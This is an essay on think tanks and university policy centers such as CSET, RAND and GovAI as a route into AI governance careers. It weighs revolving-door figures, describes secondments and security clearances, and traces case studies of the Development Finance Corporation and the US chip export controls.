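# Think tanks and university policy centers as a route into AI governance

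## What these organizations are and what their researchers do

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules and institutions should shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some people in this field draft or enforce policy inside government. Others work at research nonprofits, including those that study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A third group takes a middle route, close to government but outside it, in research jobs at think tanks. These organizations mainly do research meant to influence government policy.

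Washington alone has more than a hundred think tanks, and no agreed test separates them from advocacy groups or academic institutes. An organization is probably a think tank if it writes for officials and its senior staff have worked in government. University policy centers are think tanks inside universities. Most university research centers are not think tanks, because their researchers write mainly for other academics.

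Research is only part of the work at think tanks and university policy centers. Staff also explain existing ideas to people who might act on them, in private briefings or over coffee, and bring officials and experts together at seminars and roundtables. The research itself is more often a new synthesis of known material than an original finding. Officials rarely have time to read a whole literature, so they need someone else to do it for them.

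### Three types

Scholars of American think tanks usually sort them into three types. The oldest type is the "university without students", and the Brookings Institution is the standard example. Researchers at these think tanks choose what to study and raise money for their work from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. The think tanks hire much as universities do and give a lot of weight to a doctorate.

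Contract research organizations get most of their money from government contracts. For each contract, an agency picks a narrow question, and the organization hires people with the technical training to answer it.

Advocacy tanks are mostly younger. Donors fund them more to advance an agenda than to do open-ended research, and the tanks look for people who can tailor an argument to a particular congressional office. Well-known examples are the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity (a "501(c)(3)") may do, so some advocacy tanks run a sister organization under a different section of the tax code that allows more lobbying.

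Hiring differs widely among think tanks. In a count that is now some years old, 53% of scholars at a sample of think tanks founded before 1960 held PhDs, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at those founded later. A think tank's age is only a rough guide to its type, though, and the types overlap. Daniel Drezner, an academic who has worked with several think tanks, recalled a boss who knew which conclusions he wanted from a report and seemed to be working backwards from them.

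Applicants should also ask how centralized an organization is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has dozens of programs, including three separate China teams that can compete for the same money. A job there is a job in one program, so a friend's experience in another program may be no guide to it. At more centralized organizations, the leadership approves each research proposal and hires people into areas it has already chosen.

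### CSET, RAND and GovAI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is centralized. It opened in early 2019 as part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, with money from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the founding grant was $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy based its decision in large part on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

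He did leave, to advise the president on technology and national security, and the support grew. Open Philanthropy recorded two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million. CSET announced an extra $42 million, rather than the $46.9 million those grants add up to, but the total since 2019 exceeds $100 million on either figure.

That dependence may be ending. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. But CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list it among that year's donors, the largest of which were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, each at $1 million or more. CSET may still have been spending earlier money, since the agreement ran to 2025. Either way, the center has to find its budget outside the university.

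Helen Toner, a member of the founding team who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, took over from Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, as interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but her CSET staff biography, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as Executive Director.

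She has described CSET as a "50-person team". CSET's *Our Team* lists 56 people, seven of whom are non-resident fellows or outside affiliates. Such titles are common across Washington and usually bring little or no pay. The fellow gets a line on a CV and an affiliation to publish under, and the think tank gets a longer staff page. Counting these people therefore overstates the size of a program. Of the other 49 at CSET, about a quarter work in operations and communications, and another quarter are data scientists, engineers and survey specialists.

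CSET most resembles a university without students, but its data staff set it apart from older organizations of that type. It has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, according to its *Who We Are*, and it also translates foreign-language documents on AI into English. For a 2025 report, for example, its analysts went through nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see which Chinese companies were supplying the military. In the same year, CSET staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress, briefed agencies, and updated public tools such as a map of the semiconductor supply chain. The annual report also credits the center with "directly informing" Pentagon policy, but this is CSET's own account to its donors.

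RAND is the classic contract researcher and by far the largest of the three, with well over a thousand staff. It grew out of a project that the Army Air Forces placed with the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the Second World War, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It is based in Santa Monica, California, with offices in the Washington area and in Europe. Government clients supply most of its income. Matheny, the founding director of CSET, became RAND's president in 2022.

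RAND does part of its government work through federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. Researchers at these centers can see data that ordinary contractors cannot, and in exchange the centers accept limits on competing with private firms for other work. RAND runs one center each for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A researcher there may spend months on a question from a general's staff, and the public may never see the resulting report, although RAND also publishes a great deal of its work.

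RAND's AI center is called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Sella Nevo is its founding director, and Bill Zito heads its AI policy work. RAND's *Center on AI, Security, and Technology Staff* lists eight leaders, including these two. Others head teams on the security of AI systems and on biological risk, and three work in operations.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has moved the furthest from its university origins. It started at Yale in 2016, spent some years at Oxford, and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and Washington. Ben Garfinkel is the executive director. *Head of US Policy*, a GovAI recruitment notice, describes a Washington office that is about a year old, has six researchers on US policy, and hopes to grow to dozens of staff. GovAI publishes papers on subjects from AI regulation to forecasts of AI progress, and provides private analysis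 to officials who ask for it. It also trains more than 100 people a year through its full-time fellowship program, selected from nearly 20,000 applications.

GovAI calls itself a think tank, but *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, lists it under research nonprofits and puts CSET and RAND under think tanks. GovAI fits the definition above because its research is meant to influence government policy. Among the types of think tank, it most resembles a university without students, which fits its history.

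CSET and GovAI both say they do not engage in advocacy. CSET's policy is not to lobby for specific actions, and GovAI wants its staff to act as "honest brokers". Most research organizations would describe themselves this way, but the two do differ from openly advocacy-minded groups such as the Secure AI Project, which 80,000 Hours also lists and which campaigns for AI safety laws in the American states. Open Philanthropy has funded AI work at RAND, GovAI and CSET, and this shared donor has drawn criticism.

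### A junior researcher's week and a senior one's

In the summer of 2026, CSET was hiring several junior researchers at a level that requires a bachelor's degree and two years' experience. The duties listed in its *Research Analysts* posting give a fair idea of the work. An analyst reviews literature, cleans datasets, perhaps in Python, and writes drafts under supervision with a more senior colleague, sharing authorship. The analyst also attends briefings elsewhere in Washington, summarizes them for people who could not attend, and makes charts for slides for policy audiences. Some weeks may also include helping with a grant proposal or a report to a funder on what the last grant paid for.

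Other junior jobs involve far less research than that. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York and Washington, once advertised for a "Research Associate" who would do research but also answer a senior fellow's telephone, book travel, track monthly budget statements, prepare reimbursement vouchers, run social media accounts and send out event invitations. Few junior posts are devoted mainly to research. The other work can still be useful experience, since even fairly senior analysts in government spend much of their time writing meeting notes, talking points and speeches for other people.

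Employers also differ in who gets a by-line, and a bad choice does more harm here. At some think tanks, assistants ghostwrite for senior scholars and leave with no publications under their own names. Applicants can find this out only by asking people who have worked there.

Many think tanks have few jobs between assistant and program director, because money tied to single projects cannot reliably support mid-level staff. CSET seems to be an exception, with eight senior research analysts, seven research fellows and only one research analyst on its staff list, though the summer's hiring would have changed the proportions.

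Senior researchers spend less time on research than their titles suggest. At most think tanks they have to raise money, often for their own salaries and their assistants', and successful ones are constantly asked to join panels, take press calls and give briefings. The post of Head of US Policy at GovAI is mostly management and diplomacy. The new head will set the research agenda with the executive director, recruit and supervise researchers, build relationships with policymakers of differing politics, advise on the fellowships, and help departing staff find their next jobs. A real attraction of the post is that it does not include fundraising and has the backing of GovAI's existing funds.

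CSET once made a similar offer. When Open Philanthropy enlarged its grant in 2021, Murdick said the money let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables. Five years later, the junior analyst's job includes work on proposals and funder reports. A candidate could reasonably ask in an interview how long the current money will last, though these duties are far from proof that the freedom has gone.

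Philip Crowley, who worked at the Center for American Progress and served as an Assistant Secretary of State, said that in government others have already set the boundaries, while at a think tank "you start with a blank piece of paper." This applies most to senior people with secure funding. Contract researchers and assistants usually start with a question from the client or the fellow they work for.

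### Appointees and career officials

The officials who read this research hold their jobs on different terms, which matters to anyone who hopes to join them. In the United States, an elected administration chooses its political appointees, who usually leave when it does. A new president has roughly 4,000 such posts to fill, from cabinet secretaries down to young special assistants, and the Senate must confirm the most senior. Career civil servants come in through a formal hiring process and stay when the administration changes. Congressional staff work for a particular member or committee, which can hire and dismiss them with little procedure.

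Think tanks have their closest ties to political appointees. When a party loses the White House, many of its people take think tank posts, and some return to government when it wins again, a pattern known as the "revolving door". Someone who worked under them in a junior job may then have a former boss who is hiring for an office at the State Department. But a few years at a partisan think tank may make it harder to get a government job while the other party is in power. Far fewer posts turn over this way in Britain, where ministers bring in a small number of special advisers and permanent civil servants do nearly all the rest of the policy work.

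People who give career advice in AI governance disagree about what a think tank job is for. Some see it mainly as a way to improve the chance of getting a government post later, or to get a more senior one. Others see it as a substitute for public service, because a researcher can change policy from outside government. Still others think that people who want to govern should go straight into government, on a fixed-term fellowship if necessary, and learn the work there.

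## The case that a think tank job leads into government

Some people value a think tank job mainly for the government post that may follow. A junior researcher spends a few years close to the people who make policy, and leaves with skills, contacts, a reputation and a credential, which careers advisers together call "career capital". This argument holds even if no official ever acts on the researcher's reports. Its supporters expect career capital to matter more than direct influence on policy for most people in entry-level jobs.

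### What a junior researcher gains

The most obvious benefit of a think tank job is the contacts. Think tanks deal with congressional offices, agencies, companies and one another, so even an assistant who mostly organizes events will meet people from many parts of the policy world. Junior government jobs are often narrower, and a new congressional staffer, for example, may spend much of the day answering constituents' letters. Most of the assistant's contacts will be acquaintances who might answer a question or pass on a job notice. Only a few will know the assistant's work well enough to recommend it.

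Some think tanks also exchange staff with Congress. *The Revolving Doors of D.C.'s Think Tanks* (2015), a careers column in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, printed a letter from a student about to intern at a think tank close to one of the parties. The student had gathered that the think tank "often trades employees and staffers" with sympathetic offices on Capitol Hill. This is hearsay, but applicants can check such a reputation by asking where the last few assistants went.

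Contacts help most when they work in the right offices. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people choosing where to work, argues that specific people in specific places make the policy that shapes AI. An assistant may meet hundreds of people and still know nobody in the few offices that matter. Contacts also lose most of their value when someone moves to another country. A European who works in Washington and then goes home will find few of those contacts useful, unless the next job is on transatlantic issues.

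A close relationship with one senior colleague can be worth more than a wide network. Careers advisers distinguish a mentor, who gives advice, from a sponsor, who recommends someone when a job is open. A sponsor who becomes an assistant secretary will need special assistants and advisers quickly. Some of these are political posts, and the sponsor can recommend a former assistant whose work they already know. Even a sponsor who stays at the think tank can help, because people in Washington often ask one another to suggest candidates.

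Paul Winfree, who directed economic policy studies at the Heritage Foundation, described the same thing from the employer's side. He told Heritage (2018) that the key to how a think tank changes a government was "many good people, who know and trust each other, in the right places".

A sponsor has much less power over career civil service jobs. A former boss can mention a vacancy or give a reference, but the applicant still has to go through the formal process. Sponsorship therefore works best for people who want political posts, and it depends on who the boss is and which party wins the next election. Applicants can find out whether the people running a program have served in government and whether they have helped earlier assistants.

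Think tank staff also learn how decisions are made. To persuade an official to adopt an idea, a researcher has to know what legal authority the official holds, who could block the idea, when in the budget cycle the decision will be made, and what happened the last time somebody tried. Learning all this can take as long as coming up with the idea. Drezner, the academic who has worked with several think tanks, wrote that he could not remember knowing more than his think tank colleagues about the inner workings of a policy issue. He credited this to the gossip they picked up by being in Washington.

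People who recruit for government value this knowledge. In ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs policy fellowships, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy argue that policy work rewards immersion and coalition-building more than technical or academic brilliance. Little of what people learn through immersion is written down. An interviewee in *How to shape policy from outside government*, a later career guide, quotes a Washington saying that "those who know don't talk, and those who talk don't know." If that is right, someone outside Washington can't catch up by reading. But people can learn these things outside think tanks too, and a junior official probably learns one agency's habits faster than any outsider. A think tank offers a broader view, which matters more to people who have not yet decided where in government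 they want to work.

Think tank work also provides practice in writing, which is a more ordinary benefit and probably a more reliable one. Think tank employees who hire junior and mid-level staff tend to value writing skill most. Policy writing, unlike academic writing, is for a particular reader who has little time and wants to know what to do. Officials write many notes and speeches for other people, so an assistant who has done this for a senior fellow already knows part of the job. Staff at think tanks that give by-lines also have published work to show their next employer, whereas most memos written inside an agency stay there.

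Think tank staff outside research can move into government too. Government offices need spokespeople, special assistants and chiefs of staff, and for these jobs experience in communications or management can matter more than knowledge of an issue. Communications staff probably find the move easier than finance or human resources staff, because they already deal with officials and journalists.

Some researchers become recognized experts after only a few good papers, particularly if the papers contain something new. They then write op-eds and get calls from journalists, and each makes the next more likely. In Washington, researchers can gain this recognition before they have mastered the subject. A former official in the State Department's policy planning office recalled that nobody there learned anything once in government, and that they all relied on what they had known before. If so, a few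 years of study beforehand are very valuable to the office that hires the expert.

Assistants have trouble gaining recognition, though, because it goes mostly to people with their own research projects. It can also distract from policy. The interviewee in *How to shape policy from outside government* complained that many people treat the op-ed as an end in itself, a way to please their parents or a grandmother.

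The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who have worked in Washington. It is good evidence that a think tank job can help someone get into government, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### The revolving-door figures

Supporters of the view that think tank jobs lead into government cite figures from three administrations. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of the State Department's assistant secretaries came from think tanks. By January 2018, at least 66 current or former Heritage Foundation staff had taken jobs under Trump. The Biden administration appointed more than 100 former think tank employees to influential posts within its first year.

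The Heritage figure has the clearest origin, a June 2018 New York Times Magazine article by Jonathan Mahler. In an extract reposted in Hot Air's *How one conservative think tank is stocking Trump's government* (2018), Mahler describes Heritage as a marketing company and a policy shop but "above all" a networking group. He reports that in 2014 Heritage began building a database of about 3,000 conservatives it trusted to serve in a future Republican administration, and that several hundred of them eventually joined Trump's, including at least five cabinet members.

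These numbers are weak evidence for the value of working at a think tank. If several hundred people entered government through the database and only about 66 were Heritage staff or alumni, then most of those who benefited from the network had never worked at Heritage and only needed to be listed. According to ProPublica, Heritage later began building another such database for the next Republican administration. The project was led by Paul Dans, a New York lawyer who had never served in government before Trump's first election.

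Heritage also had an unusual opportunity in 2016. Managed Care's *It's Team Trump. But the Players Are From Think Tanks* recounts that Trump's transition team was hardly ready to fill so many vacancies. Several rival conservative think tanks employed people who had publicly opposed him. Heritage's own lobbying arm had disparaged Trump during the primaries, but Heritage came to support him in time. Even so, 66 people would fill fewer than 2% of the roughly 4,000 political posts. Other backgrounds were at least as common. ProPublica obtained a list of more than 400 early Trump appointees and found at least 36 former lobbyists on it.

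The Biden figure comes without a list of names, but announcements by individual think tanks give an idea of who was moving. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and foreign policy think tank, announced the day after the inauguration that nine of its experts and alumni were entering the administration, along with two members of its board (CNAS, 2021). Four of the nine were running CNAS programs or all of its research. Two were adjunct (non-resident) fellows, and three had already left, including a former chief executive. None was a junior researcher. Brookings also announced that the administration had chosen its scholars for "the top echelons of public service".

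Announcements like these are a poor basis for counting how many people move from think tanks into government. A think tank has an incentive to claim an adjunct fellow who becomes deputy director of the CIA, and someone with adjunct titles at two think tanks can appear on both lists. Junior staff who take junior government jobs rarely get a press release, so the announcements may also miss the people the stepping-stone argument is about.

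The State Department figure is the hardest to check. It too comes without names or any rule for deciding who "came from" a think tank, and it seems inconsistent with another count. The Week's *State Department higher-ups are mostly political appointees, not foreign service experts* reports that 51% of State Department employees at the rank of assistant secretary or above were political appointees and 30% were career diplomats. People who come from think tanks nearly always enter at that level as political appointees, so if 60% of assistant secretaries came from think tanks, their share would be larger than that of all political appointees in The Week's count. The two figures cover different ranks and perhaps different years, so this does not refute the claim, but it suggests that the 60% includes people with brief or part-time affiliations.

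Top posts at the State Department are open to outsiders. Since 1975, 80.6% of deputy secretaries of state have come from outside the career Foreign Service, according to *Deputy Secretaries and Under Secretaries of State* by the American Foreign Service Association, which represents American diplomats. But these outsiders include lawyers, business executives and former members of Congress as well as think tank scholars.

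Even perfect figures of this kind would be of little use to a job applicant, because they start from the people who got government posts. The applicant needs to know what share of think tank staff get one. Suppose that 100 appointees once worked at think tanks. That is one in ten if 1,000 people had worked at those think tanks, but one in 200 if 20,000 had. Databases of officials have the same limitation. ProPublica's *Trump Town* lets readers search for Trump appointees by former employer, but it doesn't include think tank researchers who applied for government jobs and didn't get them.

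Many of the people in these counts had worked in government before they joined a think tank. After Trump lost the 2020 election, the Heritage Foundation welcomed former officials including Andrew Wheeler, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency (*Four Trump Cabinet Members Now Call Heritage Home*). Heritage then led Project 2025, which prepared policies and personnel for the next Republican president. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, found that 144 of the project's 267 contributors had worked in Trump's first administration or on his campaign or transition teams. When former officials return to office, they add to the number of appointees who came from think tanks, even though the think tank was somewhere to wait between government jobs. Their return is not evidence that a think tank job can get a 24-year-old with no government experience into government.

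The figures support part of the argument, because they clearly show that senior think tank staff go into government, which a sponsor must do before bringing in assistants. The figures don't include the number of assistants those staff bring with them.

### Leave, temporary assignments and security clearances

Some researchers can try government without giving up their jobs. The simplest way is a leave of absence, in which the think tank or university keeps a post open while the researcher works for the government on a government salary. Federal law generally bars the employer from topping up that salary. An official who has arranged to return must also stay out of decisions that would affect the employer's finances. Leave is most useful to senior people with secure posts, since an assistant whose salary comes from a two-year grant may have no job to come back to.

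The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow people from outside employers for a fixed time. State, local and tribal governments, universities, and federally funded research and development centers all qualify as employers. Other nonprofits can qualify if one of their main functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A federal agency has to certify these nonprofits first. Private companies do not qualify. The person must have worked for the employer for at least 90 days in a regular position.

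CSET should qualify because it is part of Georgetown, and RAND should qualify through its research centers. GovAI is an independent nonprofit, so it would need certification. An alignment nonprofit that mainly publishes technical papers might have trouble showing that it serves governments. So an employer's legal form matters, as well as its reputation, to someone who hopes to use this route.

The agency and the employer negotiate who pays. The agency can give the researcher a temporary appointment and pay the salary, or leave the researcher on the employer's payroll and reimburse all, part or none of the cost. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

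Under this arrangement, the agency gets an expert without creating a permanent post, and the researcher gets government experience while keeping the old job. But somebody in the agency has to want that particular person, which favors people who already have a reputation. The assignment also carries no right to a permanent government job, so when it ends the researcher either goes back or applies like anyone else.

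A think tank can also help a researcher get a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. An employer has to sponsor the application and show that the job requires access, and the government normally grants clearances only to American citizens. Federal agencies can sponsor people, and so can contractors approved for classified work, such as RAND, which sponsors staff whose projects require access. A think tank that works entirely from public documents has no grounds to sponsor anyone.

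A current security clearance makes a candidate easier to hire. Agencies generally have to accept one another's clearance decisions, so a researcher who moves from RAND to the Pentagon may avoid a second full investigation and start months before an equally good candidate without a clearance. Someone who has been away from classified work for more than two years usually has to go through the process again. Only some jobs at some employers come with a clearance, so two researchers could leave RAND after the same number of years, one with a clearance and one without, because of the projects they joined.

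### Why junior staff leave

Most junior researchers leave a think tank after two or three years, whatever they had planned. In principle, an assistant could go on to lead research projects and eventually direct a program. The move from assistant to independent researcher is the hardest, because mid-level posts are so scarce. The top jobs almost always require substantial experience in government or elsewhere in policy, so an ambitious assistant usually has to leave and come back at a higher level. Supporters of the stepping-stone view conclude that almost nobody has a "think tank career", and that it makes more sense to plan a career in policy that includes a think tank job.

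80,000 Hours' *Think tank research* gives a similar account. It reports that young people typically stay for a few years, and that it can be hard to rise far without leaving at some point. People in communications and operations have a clearer path to promotion, but the junior ones tend to leave after about as long. The profile does not add much evidence, because it describes itself as a shallow investigation and draws on interviews with only three think tank employees.

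This pattern supports the stepping-stone view less than it first appears to. Junior staff would have to leave even if the job had taught them nothing, because the think tank has no money to promote them. High turnover alone doesn't show where people go next, and government is only one destination. 80,000 Hours also lists other think tanks, political parties, lobbying, related industries and doctoral programs. Some people leave policy altogether.

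Turnover may still help a little. Managers who expect assistants to leave have less reason to resent it, and some will help them, as GovAI expects its Head of US Policy to do for departing staff. The experience required for senior posts also gives people who want to return a reason to choose government over a company or a doctorate. Each departure also opens a job for a newcomer. These are reasons to expect some movement into government, but they don't establish that it is the usual outcome.

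A proper test would follow everyone who started a junior think tank job in a given year and count how many were in government five years later. It would also need a comparison group, ideally applicants who narrowly missed getting the same jobs, because think tanks pick people who write well and often have good degrees, and many of them would have entered government anyway.

It is just as important to compare think tanks with other first jobs. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, lists among its remaining questions whether think tanks are a good early move for a career in government, compared with the civil service, party politics or activism. Two or three years at a think tank may well improve someone's chances of a government post, but a person who could have gone straight into an agency would have spent those years learning the work there.

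## The case that outside research can replace public service

Some researchers never want a government post. They expect officials to take up their ideas, and think they can change more policy from a think tank than from a junior job in an agency. This view appeals to noncitizens who cannot take government posts, and to people who would not want to work for the administration in power. But research can substitute for public service only if it reaches officials, whereas a researcher who plans to move into government later can still gain a byline and a few contacts from a report that no official reads.

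### What an outsider can do

Todd Moss makes a practical version of the argument in *How to shape policy from outside government*, an interview with the Horizon Institute. He argues that officials are the best judges of what is feasible but have little time or freedom to think about big changes, while outsiders have more of both. Moss founded and runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works to end energy poverty, and was previously chief operating officer of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. He has spent almost his whole career trying to influence the American government from outside, apart from a period in the State Department.

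Outsiders can also follow several agencies at once, and often hear what one office is planning before officials in another do. Moss passes some of this on, and officials share information in return. He met some of these contacts when they were congressional interns and has been exchanging bits of information with them for ten years.

Most of his policy work is one- and two-page memos, each written for a particular person and never published. He wants officials to feel that a change is theirs, and publicity would get in the way. He learned the format in government. Before that, at the Center for Global Development, the standard product was a paper full of cross-country regressions. At the State Department he never saw a regression table. He regularly received summaries, usually a page or less, with only what he needed to make a decision, and when he went back to the think tank he stopped running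 regressions.

Moss thinks a researcher who translates existing analysis for officials has more influence than one of the many experts who write long reports. He thinks choosing the right problem matters just as much, because officials have a few urgent questions and ignore work on anything else. He grants that an office sometimes needs a long report, for example when it is revising nuclear safety rules.

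This advice may fit AI less well than development economics, where Moss could draw on decades of analysis that nobody had put into usable form. On some questions about advanced AI, there may be little existing analysis to translate yet, so someone has to do the original work first. Moss also says his own failure rate is "huge" and compares the work to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few pay for the rest.

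### How the Development Finance Corporation came about

Moss's biggest success was the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that supports private investment in poorer countries with loans, insurance and equity stakes. It has nothing to do with AI, but few think tank ideas are so well documented. Moss gave his own account in the Center for Global Development's *How Might Think Tanks Make Real Things Happen?* (2020). Saldinger (2018) reported on it for the development news site Devex in *How policy wonks, politicos, and a conservative Republican remade US aid*. Huie (2022) drew on 12 interviews for *CGD and the Creation of a New US International Development Finance Corporation*, which she wrote as a consultant to the think tank, and she discloses that she had also worked on the campaign for the new agency.

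The idea began inside government. In 2007 and 2008, Moss was a deputy assistant secretary of state working on Africa, and Ben Leo was a Treasury official on loan to the White House. Both were frustrated with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), the DFC's predecessor, which they thought too small and too restricted. By 2011 they were colleagues at the Center for Global Development. When President Obama promised in that year's State of the Union address to merge federal agencies, they feared that the Commerce Department would absorb OPIC. They sketched an alternative on a napkin, turned it into what the center later called a "terse 3-page memo", and shared it with a few officials.

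For the next five years they mostly promoted the idea. They met congressional staff and advocacy groups, testified to Congress, and brought in scholars from Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) so that officials would hear the same proposal from several places. In 2014 an advisory council to the president recommended a new development finance institution. One council member, who also sat on the think tank's board, had brought the research to the council.

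In 2015 Moss and Leo published a 35-page blueprint, timed for the presidential campaigns, but neither party put it in its platform. They also pitched it to Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who stood up in the first meeting and told them it was a terrible idea. He worried mainly that the agency would subsidize large corporations. Moss, Leo and a research assistant built a database of nearly 1,500 OPIC projects and found that less than 8% of its recent commitments involved Fortune 500 companies. Moss recalls that by the third conversation Corker's aide was suggesting improvements.

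An aide to Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, began drafting a bill in August 2016, when many expected Hillary Clinton to become president. Donald Trump won instead, and his first budget proposed closing OPIC. Jim Mazzarella, a longtime official at another aid agency, proposed saving OPIC with reforms from Moss and Leo's papers when he interviewed for a job on the National Security Council (NSC) staff. He got the job, built a coalition around their outline, and brought them in to answer his colleagues' objections. The White House budget office liked the idea of merging agencies, while the political staff wanted an answer to China's lending abroad. While in Vietnam in November 2017, Trump announced his support for reform.

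Members of both parties introduced the Better Utilization of Investments Leading to Development (BUILD) Act in February 2018. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, organized about 1,600 visits by its members to congressional offices. The House passed the bill unanimously, but four Republican senators held it up, so supporters attached it to an aviation bill that Congress had to pass. Trump signed it on October 5, 2018, seven and a half years after the memo.

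The law adopted much of Moss and Leo's proposal, including the power to buy equity stakes. But the U.S. Trade and Development Agency, which they wanted to merge into the new agency, fought successfully to stay separate. Moss and Leo had considered keeping OPIC's $29 billion limit on total exposure or raising it to about $42 billion, but Congress set the limit at $60 billion.

Everyone Huie interviewed called the think tank's work a critical part of the process. Mazzarella said the papers "allowed us to start on second base". These accounts are good evidence that insiders used the research, though many came from allies looking back on a shared success. One House aide who drafted the bill said the papers had informed his thinking, but he was surprised that the think tank's staff didn't approach him while he was writing it.

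It is much harder to say whether the law would have passed without Moss and Leo. Huie thinks "perhaps", but almost certainly not so quickly. She notes that only 329 of the 13,556 bills introduced in that Congress became law. But this only shows that any bill was unlikely to pass, and something other than the think tank could have helped this one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a bipartisan response to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China had put more than a trillion dollars into infrastructure and other projects abroad. Moss himself wrote that fears of China "changed everything". The White House probably wanted to act in 2017 because of China, and the blueprint explains much of what it chose to do.

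### CSET's research on chip export controls

The best-known case in AI policy is CSET's work on export controls, the rules that require companies to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. AI developers need advanced chips, and chipmakers need highly specialized machines. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* pointed out that American, Dutch and Japanese firms together held over 90% of the market for these machines. If China could not import the machines, it could not make advanced chips and would have to buy them from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Those three could then refuse to supply the Chinese military or anyone using the chips for human rights abuses.

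CSET therefore recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to bar exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and with South Korea and Taiwan on "targeted" controls on the chips themselves. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out the security case for keeping China dependent on foreign chips. A later CSET paper, *Preserving the Chokepoints*, cites a March 2021 report by Saif Khan and two colleagues on China's progress in making its own chipmaking equipment.

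The government was already moving in this direction, as the dates show.

| Date | Outside government | Inside government |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | The Trump administration starts working with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China |
| 2019 | CSET opens | The administration bars Huawei, a Chinese technology company, from buying American technology without a license |
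| 2020 | CSET publishes a brief on export controls for AI; its director, Jason Matheny, urges Congress to control equipment jointly with allies | The administration extends the Huawei rules to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology |
| January to April 2021 | CSET publishes Khan's brief and the report on Chinese equipment | President Biden takes office; Matheny and Khan join the White House |
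| October 2022 | | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| January 2023 | | The Netherlands and Japan agree to follow |

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials and gives the fullest account of how the research reached policy. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and other CSET alumni had joined the Biden administration. Chris McGuire had also joined, after leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study AI and national security. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they "quickly began translating their ideas into a plan". Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS said CSET and the commission were the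 two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the controls that followed as the most expansive export control action in decades. They covered the equipment, as CSET had recommended, but went further on chips. CSET had proposed controls targeted at harmful uses, while the Commerce Department set a presumption that it would refuse licenses for the most powerful AI chips. CSET had also warned that China might buy from other countries if the United States acted without its allies. The Biden administration acted first anyway and got Dutch and Japanese agreement three months later.

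The same people wrote the papers and then worked on the controls, and officials who were there say the ideas carried over. But this doesn't show how much the papers mattered. The new officials had instructions to work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, so someone senior already wanted the controls. McGuire also said the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to cut China off. Chhabra and Khan might have designed similar controls even if they had published nothing at CSET, although the research presumably helped them get their jobs and do them well.

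### The controls in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration offers a more recent test, because many of the officials behind the controls had left. In May 2025 it rescinded Biden's last and broadest set of chip rules, the AI Diffusion Rule. Its AI plan in July did not call for removing the existing controls, and it proposed new ones on components for chipmaking machines. But in August the administration reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By December, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, could find no clear and consistent policy (*Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, 2025).

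Researchers outside government kept supplying arguments. When Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its next chip, the B300, Lennart Heim of RAND said that even at half its performance, the chip would beat Nvidia's H100 and far exceed the Biden administration's limits. Khan warned that unlimited sales would amount to canceling the policy. In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, criticized Nvidia in a report on chip smuggling into China. Nvidia asked to meet him less than an hour later. The company evidently thought the report could harm it, but its chief executive could make his case directly to the president.

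The Wire China also reports cuts to the offices that might have used such research. Trump fired the NSC's senior director for technology in April, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had been central to the controls under Biden. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. The research was still available, but fewer officials were left to act on it. The cuts may not be the whole explanation, since Trump also wanted to use the controls as bargaining chips in trade talks, and a full staff might not have changed his mind.

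In April 2026, CNAS (2026) wrote in favor of the MATCH Act, a bill that would require allied countries to align their export controls with American ones or face unilateral action. The bill's aim is close to what CSET had recommended years earlier. But the precedents CNAS gives for the bill are government actions, going back to the talks with the Netherlands in 2018. The similarity to CSET's proposal is not enough to show that think tanks influenced the bill.

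### Why influence is hard to trace

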